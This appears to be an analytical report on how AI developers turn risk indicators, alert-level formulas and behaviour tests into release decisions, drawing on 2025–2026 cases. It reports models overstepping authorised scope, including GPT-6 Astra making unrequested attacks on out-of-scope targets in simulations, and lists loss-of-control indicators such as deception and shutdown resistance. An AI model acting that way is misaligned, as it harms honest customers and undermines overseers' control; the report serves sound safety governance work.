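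On 28 September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The reason was a measure of propensity: in internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope of what it was authorised to do.

AISI published related results for GPT-6 Astra the same day, as The Next Web reported. A pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off carried out an unrequested attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs of a full simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. Customers could already use GPT-6 Astra when AISI published the results, though with the filters on.

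The contrast between the two Astra decisions makes some sense. A company can respond to a dangerous skill by refusing certain requests or vetting users, because the threat comes mainly from people who want to misuse it. Those measures help much less when the model oversteps during an innocent task for an honest customer. But the available accounts don't include the rate of overstepping OpenAI would have accepted, and the AISI results suggest that GPT-6 Astra had a similar problem when its filters were off. So it isn't clear whether GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than its predecessor or OpenAI had raised its standard after a summer of incidents.

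### The indicator behind each decision

| Decision | Indicator | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic releases Fable and Mythos separately | biology and cyber capability tests | which users get which abilities |
| Anthropic raises its misalignment risk rating | incidents during cyber evaluations | the published rating |
| Anthropic declares its research threshold met | expected pace of future progress | the company's formal status and its warning to investors |
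| OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Astra | a cyber ability it could not rule out, later judged Critical | internal work and customers' access |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | behaviour in internal tests | the release itself |

No release decision in the table depended on training compute, a date or a public benchmark index. Capability tests led to limits on access, while a behaviour test was the only indicator publicly known to have stopped a model. Two companies over a few months are far too little evidence to establish a general pattern, and commercial or other considerations may have contributed to any of these decisions.

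### Decisions that never became public

Outsiders see only some of the decisions that indicators influence. A company may drop a model during training because of a bad test result, or find that a model passes its tests and never disclose how close it came to failing. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had an internal model, Model 2, which it did not plan to release. A company might withhold a model because it is dangerous, expensive to run, or about to be replaced by a better one, and outsiders cannot tell which reason applied.

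This makes it impossible to calculate how often the indicators are right. Suppose a company withholds ten models and publicly explains only two of those decisions, both involving obvious danger. Its record would look excellent even if the other eight models were harmless. Missed dangers are easier to discover because they may cause incidents, but a company can release a dangerous model that nobody happens to misuse.

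Even when a precaution is public, it is hard to tell whether it was justified. If OpenAI restricts Astra's cyber abilities and no major attack follows, the restrictions may have prevented one, or the danger may have been too small to warrant them. The best available check would be to retest the same model later with stronger methods, as AISI did with Mythos Preview, and see whether the original judgement holds.

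The public also learned of these decisions partly by accident. News of GPT-6.1 Astra came from a newspaper report, and Anthropic's determination appeared in a prospectus that the company had to file to sell shares. A privately held developer that made the same determination would have had no prospectus to amend.

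## Turning indicators into release rules

No publicly known release decision of 2025 or 2026 depended on training compute or a capability index. Developers can use these slower series to decide how often to test, when to start building safeguards, and what score should trigger that work. Once a model exists, they should base the decision to release it on tests of that model.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides the work in much the same way. Before the final training run, the developer uses scaling laws to predict which danger thresholds the model will probably cross, and prepares safeguards for them. It starts this early because strong security takes a long time to build, and because there is less commercial pressure to cut corners well before the launch date. During training and before release, the developer measures the model itself,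 because the predictions may be wrong. It runs tests after each set increase in effective compute, and also at fixed intervals because better prompts and tools can make a model more capable after training.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also relies on tests to show when a model has reached a threshold, provided the testers have done enough elicitation.

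### Setting an alert level

An *alert level* is a score, set below the capability threshold, at which the developer starts to prepare. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) similarly proposes that a government-led project have a significant buffer between the abilities it must report and those that would make it pause.

The size of the buffer depends on how far the score will rise before the safeguards are ready. In the worst case, the score passes the alert level the day after a test. The developer finds out one test interval later and then needs the full preparation time, while scores keep rising. The reading may also be too low, which calls for a margin. So

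alert level = threshold − growth rate × (preparation time + test interval) − margin for noise

Take a hypothetical developer with a threshold of 175 on a scale like the ECI. Scores rise by 15 points a year, safeguards take six months to prepare, tests are three months apart, and the margin is 2 points. The alert level is

175 − 15 × 0.75 − 2 = 161.75

If growth doubles to 30 points a year, the alert level falls to 175 − 22.5 − 2 = 150.5, which is about GPT-5's score.

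If the developer doesn't notice the change and keeps the old alert level, the safeguards could be up to 3.7 months late. Scores now rise from 161.75 to 175 in 5.3 months, but in the worst case the developer needs nine months to prepare the safeguards.

The doubled rate is a realistic case because METR's central estimate for Anthropic is roughly twice the old pace, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The table applies all three figures to the hypothetical developer.

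| Growth compared with before | Points a year | Alert level |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 15 | 161.75 |
| 1.3 times | 19.5 | 158.4 |
| 2 times | 30 | 150.5 |
| 3 times | 45 | 139.25 |

The estimated growth rate also depends on where the analyst thinks the trend changed. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports that Anthropic calculated its trend several times, placing the change at a different model each time. With the change at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year on Anthropic's scale.

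The 2-point margin equals one typical error in a score, so a reading would still be too low by more than the margin about one time in six. A 3.3-point margin would reduce that to one time in twenty. But even over nine months, a wrong growth rate adds more error than noise does. The typical trend error from the earlier worked example, 7 points a year, would add more than 5 points in that time.

Nine months is within the one-year range over which researchers have backtested a capability index. METR also saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop progress at Anthropic over the next twelve months, though Infobae reports that METR had little confidence in that conclusion.

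The developer can raise the alert level, and so get fewer false alarms, by testing more often or preparing faster. At the original growth rate, testing monthly instead of quarterly raises the level by 2.5 points, and cutting preparation from six months to two raises it by 5.

The formula requires a known threshold, but *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) notes that it remains unclear which thresholds are appropriate and how to set them. A general index is only a proxy for danger, so where a test of a specific danger has a usable trend, the developer should set the alert level on that test.

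Crossing the alert level should start preparation and fuller testing without blocking a release. A false alarm then only means that some work was done early. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for smaller developers, also works in stages. It starts with preliminary tests that need few resources, and it sets a general capability threshold and "pre-hazard" thresholds that come before the thresholds for specific hazards.

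### Allowing for dangers that tests miss

A noise margin treats readings as equally likely to be too high or too low, but tests for dangerous abilities miss more than they exaggerate. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, built a mathematical model of this bias. They place dangers on a single scale of severity and take the tester's estimate, ŷ, to be the highest level that any test detects. If the model's true level is Y, the chance that the estimate is no higher than y is

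P(ŷ ≤ y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to Y

Here r(u) is the rate at which the tests detect danger at level u. If r is constant, the estimate is too low by 1/r on average. Suppose r is 0.2 per point, which makes the average underestimate 5 points. There is then a 37% chance that no test has detected the danger when the model is 5 points past a threshold, and a 14% chance when it is 10 points past. The hypothetical developer should therefore lower its alert level by another 5 points, to 156.75.

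Where testers have no tests, r is zero, and repeating the existing tests doesn't help. Bova and colleagues recommend spending on both tests for severe dangers, which limit how late a tester can discover a crossing, and tests close to the current frontier, which keep the estimate up to date. They also warn that competition can stop developers from building up good tests or acting on the results. They expect the detection rates to be hard to estimate accurately, so the 5 points above only illustrate how large such a bias could be.

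### When to delay a release

When the model is ready, the developer has to compare two possible mistakes. Let C be the cost of delaying a harmless model, L the cost of releasing a harmful one, and p the probability that release would cause the harm. Releasing has an expected cost of pL. Delaying has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, since the delay is needless only if the model is harmless. Delay is the better choice when pL > (1 − p)C, or

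p > C/(C + L)

If a harmful release is 50 times as bad as a needless delay, the action level is a 1/51 probability of harm, or about 2%. Two people who put the probability at 10% and 40% should both delay, so they have no reason to spend a month settling their disagreement. Noise in the estimate matters when the plausible range crosses the action level, for example if it runs from 0.5% to 6%.

The probability p is not a test score. GPT-6 Astra's rate of 29.2% in AISI's simulation was the share of runs with an unrequested attack, and turning it into a probability of real harm requires further assumptions. Suppose a developer starts with a 5% probability that release would cause harm. Its test raises an alarm for 80% of harmful models and 10% of harmless ones. If the test raises no alarm, the probability becomes

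(0.05 × 0.2)/(0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.9) = 1.2%

After a clean result from the test with better elicitation, the probability that the model is harmful is below the 2% action level, so the developer can release it. If weak elicitation means that the test catches only half of harmful models, the probability after a clean result is 2.8%, and the developer should delay. After an alarm from the better test, the probability is 30%, so far above the action level that the developer hardly needs to confirm the alarm. Better elicitation therefore matters most after a clean result.

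People will also disagree about the cost ratio. The action level is 9% at a ratio of 10 and 0.1% at a ratio of 1,000. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, gives arguments on both sides. Decision-makers tend to give too little weight to the harm from too much caution, such as research that nobody pursues, because it is diffuse and impossible to count, while harm from too little preparation is vivid and easy to trace. RAND also warns that, taken to extremes, the appeal to unequal costs can justify almost any precaution. Under the formula, a developer who accepted a ratio of 1,000 might never release anything, because few tests could bring p below 0.1%.

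A company also has an incentive to set the ratio too low, because it pays for the delay while outsiders would suffer much of the harm. Campos and colleagues argue that regulators should set the acceptable level of risk, as they do in aviation, where the US regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

### What the delay formula leaves out

Developers can also limit a model to vetted users. Suppose that doing so is a fifth as bad as a needless delay if the model is harmless, and prevents 90% of the harm if it is not. If the harm is still 50 times as bad as a needless delay, limited release is the best choice for any probability of harm between about 0.4% and 14%. Readings of 10% and 40% now lead to different decisions, so the extra precision is worth obtaining. This wide range may help explain why Anthropic and OpenAI so often restricted access in 2026 instead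 of withholding a model.

If another company is about to release an equally dangerous model, a delay prevents only part of the harm. If the delay prevents a fifth of it, the harm at stake falls from 50 to 10 times the loss from delay, and the action level rises from 2% to 9%. But every company can reason this way at once, each pointing to the others. In its original proposal for company safety policies, METR allowed this kind of exception but expected a company that used it to state openly that its scaling was no longer safe.

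The formula also leaves out what people learn. A delay is worth more than the formula implies if it gives testers time to run an experiment that could change the decision. If nobody tests or builds anything in the meantime, the delay only postpones the harm. Releasing a model also produces information, though some of it comes from people being harmed. Delaying a public release does not reduce the risks from a model that the company's own staff already use.

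### Pairing risk indicators with control indicators

Campos and colleagues connect test results to safeguards by pairing two kinds of measure. A *key risk indicator*, such as a score on a hacking test, is a proxy for the danger. A *key control indicator*, such as the number of successful jailbreaks a month, measures how well the safeguards work. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must meet a matching threshold. Developers who can't meet it must pause development until they can.

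In one explicitly fictional example, a developer must maintain a specified level of security once a model scores 60% on the Cybench hacking test. This would keep the risk of more than $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. Fixing any two of the three quantities (acceptable risk, danger score and strength of safeguards) determines the third. In practice, few strong safeguards exist, so the main thing the developer can vary is how capable the model is.

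The best Cybench score reached 82% by the end of 2025. A leading developer that adopted the rule when the paper appeared in February would have had less than eleven months to reach the required security. That is a good reason to calculate an alert level along with the threshold.

Companies tend to neglect the control half of the pair. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one company's framework at 6% for control indicators. The company lists containment measures but doesn't specify which ones each capability threshold requires. A simple control indicator, the share of chats that pass through the filters, could have revealed within days that Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were not running on contractors' chats.

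### Precursor abilities and warning levels

A developer can also look for skills that a model needs before it can do something dangerous. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) calls these "but for" skills and arranges them on a scale from basic abilities to the "red lines" of unacceptable risk. It proposes that developers report each skill to government AI safety institutes as soon as they find it. The institutes would then warn one another.

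The approach works well while a model lacks a necessary skill, since that is strong evidence of safety. But the model may still be dangerous if a tool or a human accomplice can supply the skill. The order of the skills also does not show how soon the next one will come, so developers still need to estimate the growth rate.

Intelligence agencies have long used a similar method, called indications and warning, to detect approaching threats. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* applies it to AI systems that escape their operators' control. An *indicator* is a behaviour that would in theory signal loss of control, and an *indication* is documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred. The paper's seven indicators include deception, resistance to shutdown and the unauthorised acquisition of resources.

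| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | no indicator observed |
| 1 | only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3 | a consistent pattern of incidents across different uses |
| 4 | widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, or measurable harm |
| 5 | control has failed, corrections don't work, and harm is large |

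The Institute for Security and Technology reports that all seven indicators have already appeared in tests, research and real deployments. That alone would rule out levels 0 and 1. The scale gives officials and engineers a common vocabulary, but its upper levels are lagging indicators because they require widespread incidents or harm. Incident counts also rise when more people look for incidents. A government could reasonably use the levels to decide when to hold emergency meetings, but a developer needs earlier indicators to decide on a release.

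### Fixed triggers or continuing judgement

Some researchers want developers to decide in advance how they will respond to a test result. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) argues that developers should agree on thresholds while designing a test, not debate them during it. One example threshold is a model succeeding 10% of the time at writing code that spreads through a network and causes damage. METR (2024) likewise wanted test protocols for company commitments to depend as little as possible on subjective judgement. The reason is that a team with a finished model and a launch date will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

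A fixed number such as a 10% criterion means little unless the rule also specifies the number of attempts, the harness and the budget. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* proposes that developers halt when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, with an independent body deciding whether it has. It argues that OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement comes too late, because the leading indicator for that threshold requires a model that already surpasses the best human researchers. The criticism is fair, but someone would have to build and validate a test with much longer tasks before anyone could apply the two-month trigger. Two months of work is about 330 hours, some 20 times the longest horizon that METR considered reliable on version 1.1 of its suite.

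RAND is sceptical of automatic trip wires. AI systems have already passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks meant to last for years, but no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. RAND explains that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people disagree about their significance when models reach them, and the right response depends on the circumstances. It therefore uses indicators to structure continuing assessment and ties each one to a question on which forecasters disagree.

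| Area | What to watch | Question it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on new problems | tests that memorisation can't solve | whether current methods are enough |
| Automation of AI research | share of research tasks that AI does | whether progress will feed on itself |
| Economic value | productivity, and use beyond pilot projects | how fast abilities change the economy |
| Spending on compute | cost of training runs, and the gains they bring | whether returns to scale are falling |
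| Sensitive abilities | government tests related to national security | whether knowledge becomes practical ability |

RAND also matches policies to evidence. Security measures should respond to abilities a model has demonstrated, before it is widely used. Labour policy can wait for measurable effects on jobs and wages, although governments need years to build the programmes they would then expand. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts.

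Despite its warning about triggers, RAND recommends some concrete ones for reassessing plans, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or substantially automating more than half of AI research. These triggers start a review but don't specify the response. That seems right for planning, but a release decision allows less time, and if a launch date is approaching, an open-ended review may not stop the launch.

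The history of Anthropic's policy gives some evidence on both sides. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea with METR and led the work on version 3 at Anthropic, explains the retreat from that commitment in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He believes the old policy made the company's defences against jailbreaks much stronger because it gave many departments one clear goal. But the next security standard meant protecting models from state-backed hackers, perhaps within two years, and he saw no plausible way to do that without something like a pause. Staff no longer felt the same urgency, and the pressure began to distort risk assessment.

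He also describes a *grey zone* in which a company can neither show that a risk is low nor convince others that it is high. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stronger safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that the risk from weapons was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. In the delay formula, this means the plausible range extended both above and below the action level throughout that period.

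In comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, critics argue that a company has not committed to anything if it can rewrite the rule whenever it likes, and that some people chose their careers partly because of the original promise. Karnofsky answers that his writing on such commitments always relied on them leading to regulation and allowed for exceptions. The critics are right that a company's promise to halt means little if the company can withdraw it just before it applies. But Karnofsky's account suggests that commitments work when the company can carry them out.

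A sensible compromise is to fix the procedure in advance and leave more room for judgement in the response. A developer could commit to holding a release once a test result crosses a stated level, giving named outside reviewers two weeks to examine the evidence, and publishing the reasons for its decision. If the reviewers miss the deadline, the hold continues. This makes a warning harder to ignore without requiring anyone in 2026 to know how to respond to a 2028 model. A commitment to halt all development would probably need to be legally binding.

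### Gaming

Once an indicator has consequences, people have a reason to influence it. Karnofsky worries that staff who consider a safeguard unreasonable will follow the rule's wording but not its purpose. A developer could also train on material close to the test, put little effort into eliciting the model's capabilities, or redefine the threshold as the model approaches it. The people making these doubtful choices may sincerely believe each one is right.

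RAND recommends that organisations outside the laboratories run benchmarks with new questions every month and hidden test sets under strict access controls. Developers can make threshold changes easier to detect by publishing results for at least one model under both the old and new definitions. The alert-level formula also discourages developers from evading the rules by testing less often, because longer gaps between tests lower the alert level. If scores rise by 15 points a year, each extra month between tests lowers it by 1.25 points.

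### Correlated, missing and conflicting readings

RAND advises decision-makers to combine several imperfect signals, but signals that share errors add less than they seem to. The number of independent readings that n equally correlated ones are worth is

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Five indicators with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.7 independent ones. So much of the public data comes from METR's tasks that several indicators which appear to agree may amount to little more than one.

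Developers also need a rule for combining alarms. If each of five independent tests gives a false alarm 5% of the time, a developer that acts on any single alarm will act needlessly 23% of the time. If it waits for all five, and each test catches 80% of real dangers, it will catch only about a third of them. One alarm should be enough to start preparation, which costs little. Before withholding a model for months, the developer should look for a second test with different tasks and scoring, unless the first result already shows a probability of harm far above the action level.

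People can easily mistake a missing result for a reassuring one, so it is safer to assume that scores have kept rising since the last reading. If the hypothetical developer last measured 158 four months ago, it should assume 163 today, which is above its alert level of 161.75. If a release test is missing, the developer should use its probability from before testing, which in the earlier example was 5%, high enough to delay. Outsiders can treat redactions similarly by keeping a wide range for the growth rate until someone publishes the evidence.

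Averaging slow indicators that conflict can hide their disagreement. As thezvi points out, in 2026 the evidence for a lasting acceleration was weaker from Anthropic's public models alone than from its internal ones. Todd adds that the price of computing might be rising, which would fit with algorithms improving quickly relative to the supply of chips. According to Infobae, METR cautions that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. But METR also says further automation of research could speed progress up again.

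New data may not resolve such conflicts. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so the same evidence can fit opposing views. The paper still describes better access to indicators as valuable. When setting an alert level, the developer should use the faster of the credible growth rates, because preparing too late does much more harm than preparing too early. For a release decision, a direct test of the model should override an index. If two tests of the same ability conflict, the developer should go by the more alarming result unless it finds a fault in that test, since an attacker needs only one method that works.

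### Assigning each indicator a use

In the table's last column, "synthesis" means that the entry is inferred from the evidence as a whole and that none of the named sources proposes it in this form. Both formulas and the quarterly, half-yearly and yearly review intervals are also syntheses. The intervals suit a developer with growth of about 15 points a year. If growth doubles, halving the test interval keeps the rise between tests the same.

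| Indicator | Use | Review | Action | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, chips and data centres | how many large models to expect | yearly | build testing capacity | synthesis |
| Capability index, time horizon | growth rate, alert level | every 3 months | start safeguards, test more often | synthesis |
| Unreleased models' scores, pace of research | check on the growth rate | every 3 months | recalculate the alert level | RAND for the monitoring, synthesis for the action |
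| Expert forecasts | scenarios for growth | every 6 months | add faster or slower scenarios | synthesis |
| Precursor abilities | early warning of one danger | each model, before release | report, then run the full test | Apollo Research for the reporting, synthesis for the full test |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | release decision | each version | release, restrict or delay | Campos and colleagues for the tests, synthesis for the choice |
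| Behaviour tests, incidents | how far to let the model act alone | each version, then continuously | restrict, retest or withdraw | synthesis |
| Control indicators | whether safeguards work | continuously | hold until they do | Campos and colleagues |
| Jobs, wages and productivity | labour policy | every 3 months | expand support for workers | RAND |
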